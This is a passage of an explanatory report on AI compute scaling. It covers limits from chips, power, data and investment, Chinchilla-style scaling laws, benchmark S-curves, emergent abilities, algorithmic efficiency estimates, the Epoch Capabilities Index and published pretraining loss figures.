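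The leading developers can postpone this by acquiring a larger share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the computing power of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If they started with 20% and quadrupled their computing power each year while the world's total tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. After that, their computing power could grow only as fast as chip production.

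*Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, projected that the world's stock of AI chips would grow 2.25-fold a year and reach 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027. That path implies about 18 million at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then. Production can rise suddenly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026.

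### Electrical power

The power needed for the largest runs has grown by a factor of 2.1 a year, and Epoch AI projects that one run could need about 10 gigawatts (GW) by 2030. Few power plants generate that much. The equipment in the 99 data centres that Epoch AI tracked in late 2026 drew 15.7 GW in total, so a 10 GW run would need almost two-thirds as much power as all of them.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin as the largest planned site, at about 2.3 GW when it is complete in 2028. A 10 GW training run would need more than four sites of that size.

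Developers could spread training across several sites. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro on more than one cluster, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. This suggests that multi-site training is feasible but doesn't prove it, because several clusters can be on the same campus. In mid-2026, Epoch AI wrote that linking separate campuses into one cluster was still uncommon and had been demonstrated only below the largest scale.

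Developers can also add power quickly with on-site gas generation or with solar panels and batteries. OpenAI says it has already reached its 2029 goal of 10 GW of computing capacity in the United States (The Decoder, *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal years ahead of schedule*). Much of this capacity is under contract but not yet operating, since OpenAI's data centres had only 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. OpenAI has paused a project in the United Kingdom because of high energy costs.

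### Human-written text

Larger models need more training text to make good use of their compute. The amount used to train language models has grown 2.7-fold a year, and by 2025 Qwen3 had been trained on about 36 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimates the stock of public human-written text at 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. If training datasets grew from Qwen3's size at 2.7-fold a year, they would reach the low end of that range in about a year and the high end in a little over three.

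Images, audio and video could increase the stock of training data tenfold or more, if training on them improves the abilities that developers care about. Synthetic data may be more useful. In early 2024, OpenAI's models were already generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year, though most of that text was not produced for training. Reinforcement learning needs even less human text. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning training started from tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and answers and generated trillions of tokens.

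Synthetic data works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. It is less certain to help elsewhere, because a model may not be able to generate examples of abilities it lacks. The shortage of text therefore seems more likely to change what models learn from than to stop training compute from growing.

### Investment

Money is the most serious constraint because it also determines how many chips and power plants companies can build. According to Epoch AI, worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has been growing by about 70% a year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that this spending was on course to exceed the cash from the companies' operations in the third quarter of 2026, which would force them to borrow or draw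 on savings.

Even sustaining the current growth in chip supply would soon become very expensive. If chip performance per dollar rises 1.49-fold a year, spending must grow 1.7-fold a year for new capacity to grow 2.5-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2026, spending would reach about $8 trillion in 2030. Spending on that scale is hard to imagine unless AI greatly accelerates economic growth, so growth in the supply of new chips will probably slow well before then.

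The case for continued investment depends on revenue. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. Epoch AI concluded in an August case study that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth at the leading developers. But companies commit to data centres years before they earn anything from them, so construction could slow if investors lost confidence, even while revenue was rising.

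### The projection for 2030

Epoch AI projects that the largest training runs will reach about 10^29 FLOP by 2030. The largest AI cluster of 2020 would have needed more than 3,000 years to complete one such run. The projection assumes that a developer can obtain about $200 billion of hardware and 10 GW of power, and that investors expect AI to earn enough to justify the expense. It also assumes that developers find enough useful data and that their methods keep working at larger scale.

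Epoch AI describes the projected compute as 1,000 times that of the leading models of 2025, but it is only 200 times the estimate for Grok 4. Reaching it from Grok 4 by the start of 2030 would take growth of about 3.2 times a year, slower than the recent rate of 5 times a year. The projection could therefore be met even if training runs stopped getting longer.

There should also be enough chips. At 40% utilisation, a six-month run of 10^29 FLOP would need about 16 million H100-equivalents. If spending on chips stopped growing after 2026 but performance per dollar kept improving by a factor of 1.49 a year, the world would have roughly 280 million by the end of 2029, and the run would need about 6% of them.

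Power would be a tighter constraint. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, 16 million H100-equivalents would draw about 13.5 GW. Fitting the run into 10 GW would require chips that use a quarter less energy for the same work, which is a modest improvement over three or four years. A run of this size looks physically feasible by 2030, provided one developer can afford it and can train across several sites.

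## How more compute lowers error and raises test scores

More compute lowers a model's pretraining loss, which is its average error in predicting text it has not seen, and models with lower loss usually score higher on benchmarks. Researchers can predict loss from compute fairly accurately, but predicting benchmark scores from loss is much harder.

### From compute to loss

To measure loss, researchers give a model text it was not trained on and record the probability it assigns to each actual next token. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. A loss of 2 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of 13.5%, and a loss of 1.9 to 15%.

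*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so every tenfold increase in compute lowered loss by about 11%. The number of parameters mattered far more than their arrangement into layers. The researchers expected the trend to flatten eventually because loss can't fall to zero, but they saw no sign of flattening in their data.

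Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted a formula that includes a floor:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. Many words could follow "She opened the", and no amount of training reveals which one a particular author chose. A/N^a is the additional loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the additional loss due to limited training data. Both shrink slowly, with a doubling of parameters reducing the first by 21% and a doubling of tokens reducing the second by 18%.

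Compute is about 6 × N × D, so a developer with a fixed budget can enlarge the model only by training it on fewer tokens. Making the model 1% larger and the training text 1% smaller lowers the size term by about a% and raises the data term by about b%. At the best split, these two changes cancel out:

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that if a and b are equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is the same at every compute budget. A developer with 100 times more compute should then train a model ten times larger on ten times as many tokens.

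Kaplan and colleagues' results had instead implied that 100 times more compute should be used to train a model 29 times larger on only 3.5 times as many tokens. Developers largely followed this advice, and most of the largest models up to early 2022 were trained on about 300 billion tokens, regardless of their size.

Hoffmann and colleagues traced the disagreement partly to the learning rate, which sets how much the training algorithm adjusts the model at each step. Developers normally lower the rate during a run, and the final loss is lowest when the rate finishes falling just as training ends. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models and estimated the results of shorter training from partway through long runs, when the rate was still high. Their estimated losses were therefore higher than a short run with a schedule matched to its length would have reached. Many of their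 models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the best split for very small models was a poor guide to the best split for larger ones.

To test their advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, compared with 60.0% for Gopher, and did better in 51 of the 57 subjects. Chinchilla also had a better training algorithm and a slightly different mix of text, so the change in model size and amount of training data may not account for the whole gain.

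In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues found that the published constants were flawed. They reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a chart, refitted the formula and obtained E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding b to 0.28 had made the fit worse. The published constants imply an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla used 20. The refitted constants imply about 20, which agrees with Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods.

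### What 100 times more compute does to loss

The table applies the refitted formula to models trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Each row has 100 times the compute of the row above.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Fall in loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 290 million | 5.8 billion | 2.93 | | 5.4% |
| 10^21 | 2.9 billion | 58 billion | 2.31 | 21% | 10.0% |
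| 10^23 | 29 billion | 580 billion | 2.03 | 12% | 13.1% |
| 10^25 | 290 billion | 5.8 trillion | 1.91 | 6% | 14.8% |
| 10^27 | 2.9 trillion | 58 trillion | 1.86 | 3% | 15.6% |

The 21% fall in the second row matches what Kaplan and colleagues' power law gives for any hundredfold increase in compute. The two formulas diverge at larger scales because the loss is approaching its floor of 1.82. The part of the loss above the floor still shrinks by about 56% for every hundredfold increase, but it makes up less and less of the total.

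The formula gives only about a 17% drop in loss for the 260,000-fold increase in compute from GPT-2 to Grok 4. This figure is rough because neither model closely matches the formula's assumptions.

The last three rows are extrapolations, because even the largest model that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, combined with their longest training run, would have used only about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. With the original constants, the fall between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP would be 8% instead of 6%. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula by fitting it to smaller runs and predicting larger ones, and found that its errors grew as the gap in compute between the two widened.

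Developers now often deliberately train on more than 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a ratio of 20 gives the lowest loss for a given training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. A smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, had about 150 training tokens per parameter.

### From loss to benchmark scores

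Small differences in loss can accompany large differences in ability. The refitted formula predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, yet their MMLU scores differed by 7.6 points. Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens take little knowledge or reasoning to predict. A model that learns to do long division will predict the answers to division problems slightly better, but those answers make up so few of the tokens that the average hardly changes.

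Benchmark scores also can't rise indefinitely. They start near the score for guessing and end near 100%, or a little lower if some of the official answers are wrong. Between these limits, scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. The usual formula is the logistic curve:

score = floor + (ceiling − floor) ÷ (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here x is the base-10 logarithm of compute, m is the value of x at which the score is halfway between floor and ceiling, and k sets how steep the curve is.

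Suppose the floor is 0%, the ceiling is 100% and k is 1. Ten times more compute then raises a model's score from 50%, the midpoint, to 73%, a gain of 23 points. The same increase adds only about 3 points near either end, raising a score of 95.3% to 98.2% and a score of 1.8% to 4.7%. In each case, the odds of a correct answer rise by the same factor, 2.7. This changes the outcome on many questions when the odds start even, but on few when they start at 20 to 1, because few wrong answers are left to correct.

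The S shape makes sense if a benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. A weak model can answer only the few easiest ones. As it improves, it begins to answer the many questions of medium difficulty and its score climbs quickly, then slows when only the hardest remain. If all the questions were equally difficult, the curve would be steeper. If they fell into separate easy and hard groups, the curve could have two steep stretches with a plateau between them.

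This curve describes a typical path, but individual scores can stray from it because scoring discards information. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces each step in calculating multiple-choice scores for five families of models on 12 benchmarks. On one set of school science questions, the probability of the correct answer rose reliably with compute (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. That share fell to 40% when the probability was measured relative to the other options. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

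Scaling laws for loss describe only how the probability of the correct text changes. Predicting a multiple-choice score also requires predicting how the probabilities of the wrong options change. For example, a larger model may give the correct answer a probability of 20%, up from 10%, and still get the question wrong because its probability for a wrong option has risen from 5% to 25%.

### How closely scores follow compute

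GPQA is a set of doctorate-level multiple-choice science questions. Epoch AI reports an R² of 0.45 between training compute and GPQA scores across models, which means that differences in compute statistically account for 45% of the variation in scores. A tenfold increase in compute was associated with scores about 14 points higher on GPQA and 19 points higher on the hardest level of the MATH competition problems.

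These slopes depend on which models are included. In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (2025), Denain gives 12 points for GPQA and 17 for the same MATH problems. The GPQA slope applies only above 10^24 FLOP, because most models trained with less compute scored close to chance. Those models are on the flat lower end of the S-curve, and a straight line fitted through all the models would have understated the gains above 10^24 FLOP.

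GPT-4.5 was an early test of whether the trend would continue beyond GPT-4's scale. Epoch AI found that it scored about 20 points higher on GPQA than GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and 26 points higher on the hardest MATH problems, and judged these gains to be roughly what scaling predicted. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 14 points on GPQA and 19 on those MATH problems, gains of this size would correspond to about 25 times more compute. GPT-4.5 used an estimated ten times as much as the original GPT-4, so it probably gained from better methods or data as well. The comparison is good evidence that larger pretraining runs were still improving scores, but it can't confirm how many points each tenfold increase adds.

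A much larger study, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), examined the best scores developers had achieved with a given amount of pretraining compute. It used about 5,000 existing model evaluations and 2,000 new ones, covering six benchmarks. For each benchmark, it fitted an S-curve to the 98th percentile of scores, the level that only 2% of models with similar compute exceed. At 10^24 FLOP, this level was 42% on GPQA, 54% on the hardest MATH problems and 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

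A curve fitted to models from one period still held for the next on GPQA and three other benchmarks, where the share of newer models scoring below it stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On mathematics, newer models kept scoring above the curve, so compute alone did not reliably predict the scores developers could achieve.

Compute improved these predictions less than the curves suggest. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the share of newer models scoring below the S-curve missed its target by 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. Zhang and colleagues also reduced the benchmarks to three underlying factors that explained about 95% of the variation in scores, but only one of them clearly rose with compute.

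Scores rose less consistently with compute for models that had only been pretrained than for the best post-trained models, and larger pretrained models sometimes scored lower than smaller ones. The pretrained models scored close to the best post-trained models on tests of knowledge, but far below them on mathematics and instruction-following. This suggests that pretraining compute most directly affects what a model knows, while its mathematics scores depend heavily on post-training.

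Comparing models within families removes some of the noise. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) analysed about 100 public models and found that families differed mainly in how efficiently they turned compute into general ability. Once the analysis allowed for this, scores on many tasks followed smooth S-curves, including some tasks where progress had looked abrupt. Results on simpler benchmarks also predicted how well GPT-4 carried out multi-step tasks as an agent.

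### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Some abilities seem to appear only in larger models. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". By this definition, nobody could have predicted an emergent ability by extrapolating from smaller models.

Versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems, such as three-digit addition, until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then improved sharply. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM had a similar design but used about eight times as much training compute (2.5 × 10^24 FLOP), and it later scored well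 above chance.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that such jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has five tokens and counts as correct only if all five are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^5. As p rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the score rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, while the average number of wrong tokens falls evenly from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

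They tested this explanation on GPT-3 models doing two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jump became a smooth improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. The researchers also produced artificial jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

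Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this argument. They found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the probability of the correct answer was already rising in small models whose scores were still near chance. But they thought scoring didn't fully explain the jumps, which also occurred on tasks where the model only had to choose from a list. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that multiple-choice scoring is also all-or-nothing, since a small change in probability can switch the model's choice.

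Later experiments found jumps that remained even under scoring rules that give partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' scores on MMLU and a similar set of Chinese exams during training. Performance began to improve only once pretraining loss fell below a certain level, whether measured by accuracy or by the probability of the correct answer. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models on addition many times, changing only the random starting conditions. The results fell into separate clusters of success and failure, even on a continuous measure of error. A jump between two model sizes could therefore be partly luck if researchers trained only one model of each size.

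*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some, but not all, of the reported jumps in test scores.

If strict scoring causes a jump, forecasters can often predict it by using a more sensitive measure on smaller models. The tests must be large, because a model that gets each token right 30% of the time will complete a five-token answer correctly about once in 400 attempts, and would probably score zero on a 100-question test. If the jump comes from a real threshold in learning, more questions will not help, and forecasters need another sign that a model is close to the threshold, such as its pretraining loss.

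The jump in scores can matter in practice even when the scoring rule causes it. A calculation with one wrong digit is useless to an engineer, so a model may become useful quite suddenly even though its underlying accuracy has improved gradually.

### Why correlations do not isolate compute

Data and methods improved over the same years as compute, so comparing scores across models overstates the effect of compute. Suppose that compute grows fivefold a year, that a tenfold increase in compute adds 7 points to a score, and that better data and methods add another 5 points a year. Scores would then rise by about 10 points a year, and a chart of scores against compute would show a gain of about 14 points for every tenfold increase, twice the true effect.

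The estimated slope can also be too shallow if the data include many small, efficient models that score as well as much larger older ones. Denain found that recent models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Microsoft's Phi-4 outperformed older models trained with the same compute. The comparison also left out many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, because Epoch AI had no compute estimates for them.

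Post-training and inference compute also affect scores. Zhang and colleagues estimated that the best score for a model with 13 billion parameters on the hardest MATH problems rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models in their data. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that depends more on knowledge than MATH does, it rose from 15% to 52%. Some of these gains came from more compute, since newer models of a given size train on more tokens, but better methods must have contributed much of the gain in mathematics.

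Hoffmann and colleagues avoided these problems for small models by training hundreds that differed only in scale. At Chinchilla's scale they had only two comparable runs, and the largest runs of 2025 used more than 800 times as much compute.

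## How much of the gain came from compute and how much from better methods

Better methods have probably contributed more than extra training compute to the gains since GPT-4, whereas compute contributed more before then. The split is approximate because some methods save compute only in large training runs, and developers need compute to discover new methods.

### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

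Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance with the methods available at a given date. If reaching some level takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP one year and 3 × 10^24 the next, efficiency has tripled. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the usual term for such gains, "algorithmic progress", a slight misnomer because better training data also reduce the compute needed.

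Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference date. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP, and a year later trains another with five times as much compute and methods that are three times as efficient. The second run uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP but produces a model that would have needed 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP with the old methods, so effective compute has grown 15-fold. After another year at the same rates, the total growth would be 225-fold, with a factor of 25 from compute and 9 from methods.

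### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

To measure efficiency, researchers have to judge when an old model and a new one perform equally well, and often nobody has given the two models the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which solves this problem. They give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and predict every score with one formula:

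score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ is the S-shaped logistic curve, which runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce 1,324 real scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Models tested on both an easy benchmark and a hard one link the two, so an old model and a new one can be placed on the same scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. Ho and colleagues dropped any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer because it would add too little to these links.

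The scores determine only differences in capability, so the researchers had to choose a zero point. They set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65, and the formula predicts that they score 83% and 93% on WinoGrande. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.65 and a slope of 3, GPT-5 would score 50% and GPT-4 only 4%. The published ECI rescales these values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a later version with better-justified uncertainty estimates.

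A single score can't show a model's strengths and weaknesses on particular tasks. Claude models do better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicts and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models show the reverse. How much improvement a point represents also depends on the formula used to calculate the score. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the ECI to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100.

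### What compute alone adds to the index

Comparing models that were trained with the same methods and differ mainly in size gives the clearest measure of how compute affects the ECI. Meta trained its Llama 2 models on the same amount of text, so the 70-billion-parameter model used ten times as much compute as the 7-billion-parameter one. The larger model scored 15 points higher. The largest Llama 3.1 model used about 50 times as much compute as the smallest and scored 14 points higher, or about 8 points for every tenfold increase in compute.

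The table applies this range, 8 to 15 points for every tenfold increase in compute, to models that came after GPT-4.

| Model | Training compute relative to GPT-4 | ECI | Gain over GPT-4 | Gain expected from compute alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1 | 126 | | |
| GPT-4.5 | 10 | 138 | 11 | 8 to 15 |
| Grok 4 | 24 | 147 | 21 | 11 to 21 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.6 | 142 | 16 | 2 to 3 |
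| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0.23 | 140 | 13 | −10 to −5 |

Compute alone could account for GPT-4.5's gain and perhaps for Grok 4's. It explains very little of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and Qwen3 comfortably beat GPT-4 with less than a quarter of the compute. These comparisons are rough, since GPT-4's score has an uncertainty interval of 121 to 130 and the compute figures are estimates. They may also overstate the contribution of compute. Within the Llama 3.1 family, the last sixfold increase in compute added only 3.5 points, so the return on compute at the scale of these models may be lower than the assumed range.

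### Estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency

The standard historical estimate is that better methods reduced the compute needed for a given accuracy of text prediction by a factor of about three each year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a scaling law to language models from 2012 to 2023, allowing the same model size and amount of data to achieve more in later years. They also concluded that growth in compute had contributed more than better methods over that period.

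Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the gain from better methods was about sixfold a year. They used the capability scale to compare how much compute models from different dates had needed to reach the same level. Their estimate was higher than earlier ones, but they considered it broadly consistent with them. Part of the difference is probably real, because benchmark scores reflect post-training improvements that a measure of text prediction doesn't capture.

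A much higher estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with capability scores from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. For each level of capability, the paper fits a line over time through the training compute of models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given level fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year from 2023 to 2025.

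Individual pairs of models show how rates this high arise. DeepSeek-V2 came close to GPT-4's ECI score 14 months later with about a twentieth of the compute, which is a 14-fold gain a year. Qwen3-235B-A22B passed GPT-4.5 two months after GPT-4.5's release with one forty-fourth of the compute. This 44-fold difference overstates how much methods improved in those two months, because GPT-4.5 used far more compute than other methods that already existed or soon would needed to reach the same level.

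A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 drive the result. Both models are widely seen as having used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The commenter expected the same procedure to give something close to the older estimates if these two models were left out. The objection seems right if the aim is to measure how fast the best methods improve. The higher figure instead measures how quickly other developers can match a leading model with less compute. Those developers have the advantage of knowing that the level is reachable, and they can train on text that stronger models wrote.

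The table combines each estimate with growth in training compute of 5 times a year, again using logarithms to work out the shares.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Share from compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2012 to 2023 | 3× | 15× | 59% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 30× | 47% |
| MIRI, low | 16× | 80× | 37% |
| MIRI, high | 60× | 300× | 28% |

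The share from compute is smaller still for the models that performed best. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of these used less than three times its training compute, so compute grew by at most 1.55 times a year. With efficiency improving sixfold a year, compute would account for about 20% of the gain. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* gives a guess that better methods account for perhaps 60% or 80% of overall progress, which fits this range.

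### Methods that pay off only at scale

These calculations apply the same efficiency multiplier to small and large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this assumption by training models with and without certain innovations. Most of the innovations reduced compute by about the same factor at any scale, but their combined saving was less than tenfold. When the researchers extrapolated to larger runs, two changes accounted for 91% of the total gain, and both produced larger gains as scale increased.

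One change in method was replacing the LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward, with the Transformer, which processes a whole passage at once during training. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the measured gain from this change as about 6-fold in runs of 10^15 FLOP and 28-fold at 10^17. The extrapolated gain at the scale of the original 2017 Transformer is 91-fold. The other change came in 2022, when Hoffmann and colleagues corrected how developers split compute between a larger model and more training text.

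A developer limited to 10^17 FLOP would therefore have missed most of the Transformer's advantage. When a method helps more at larger scale, some of the gain that appears to come from the method comes from the added compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found a similar pattern in its small experiments, where some advances helped small models straight away and others began to help only as compute rose.

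This finding matters less for the period since 2019 than one might expect from the 91% figure. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the switch from LSTMs was complete before the period began. The extrapolation stops at 2 × 10^23 FLOP, less than GPT-3 used. It also covers only pretraining, so it excludes reinforcement learning for reasoning, which produced much of the progress after 2024.

### Reasoning models and the faster rise in the index

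OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Since then the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The smaller of the two, o1-mini, scored 137, while the best earlier model had scored 130. That 7-point gain was more than a year's progress at the slower rate.

DeepSeek's models come closest to a controlled comparison. DeepSeek built R1 from V3 by adding reinforcement learning, which increased training compute by about 18%, and released it less than a month later. V3 scored 133 and R1 140. The extra compute should have added only about one point, at 8 to 15 points for every tenfold increase. Alibaba's two July 2025 versions of Qwen3-235B-A22B show a similar gap, with the reasoning version scoring 145 and the ordinary version 139.

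R1 also used more inference compute, because it wrote out long chains of working. Part of the gain from reasoning models therefore came from using compute in a new way, which was new mainly because earlier models gained little from it. Reinforcement learning made longer working useful by training models to try an approach, check it and start again.

Reinforcement learning also took little extra compute to expand at first, because it started at about a hundredth of pretraining compute. From there, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises total training compute by only 9%, while a tenfold increase in pretraining raises it almost tenfold. But the next tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would nearly double the total, and the one after that would multiply it by more than five.

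*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the length of tasks that models can complete, argues on similar grounds that developers got this burst of progress without their compute costs growing any faster. Its author's best guess was that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027. Progress on the ECI had not slowed by mid-2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 162.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* tested several explanations of the speed-up on four measures of capability. On three of the measures, the best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning line rising two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI could not separate the causes, because reinforcement learning, inference compute and written-out reasoning all increased within the same few months.

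Part of the acceleration could also come from the choice of tests. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, and most benchmarks consist of such questions, so models may have improved more on benchmarks than on work that is harder to mark. The jump from V3 to R1 is probably too large for this to explain all of the acceleration.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

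Each main GPT release up to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. By that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP. OpenAI instead used less compute to pretrain GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 scored 12 points higher on the ECI.

OpenAI would have struggled to find enough chips for the larger run. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that the company had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have taken at least 200,000 of them, probably more. This would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, while the company also needed chips to serve customers and run experiments. Josh You thought a hundredfold increase in training compute might be feasible every three years, but not every two, because that would require computing capacity to grow tenfold each year.

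GPT-4.5 had also been a commercial disappointment. In You's view, OpenAI considered it worse at coding than the smaller October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often called Claude 3.6 Sonnet. GPT-4.5 scored about three points higher on the ECI, so its extra pretraining had improved its general ability but not its coding, which many customers were paying for. Adding reinforcement learning to a smaller model offered more improvement for the same money and produced a model that was cheaper to run.

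GPT-5 therefore shows that reinforcement learning was a better use of the same chips in 2025, not that pretraining had stopped working. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger pretraining runs once it had more chips and the easy gains from reinforcement learning had shrunk.

### Loss histories from OpenAI and Anthropic

Until late 2026, outsiders had to infer the contribution of pretraining from finished models. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5. He suggested that developers use loss to set common limits, and pass each one only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December with his own company's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool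 for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but notes that it does not capture the effect of reinforcement learning at all.

Kaplan compared loss with scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported his figures for four OpenAI models in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
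| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, yet o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. Nearly all of that gap must come from later training and inference compute. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than any of them but scored 12 points lower than o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were also almost equally good at predicting text, but scored 130, 133 and 140.

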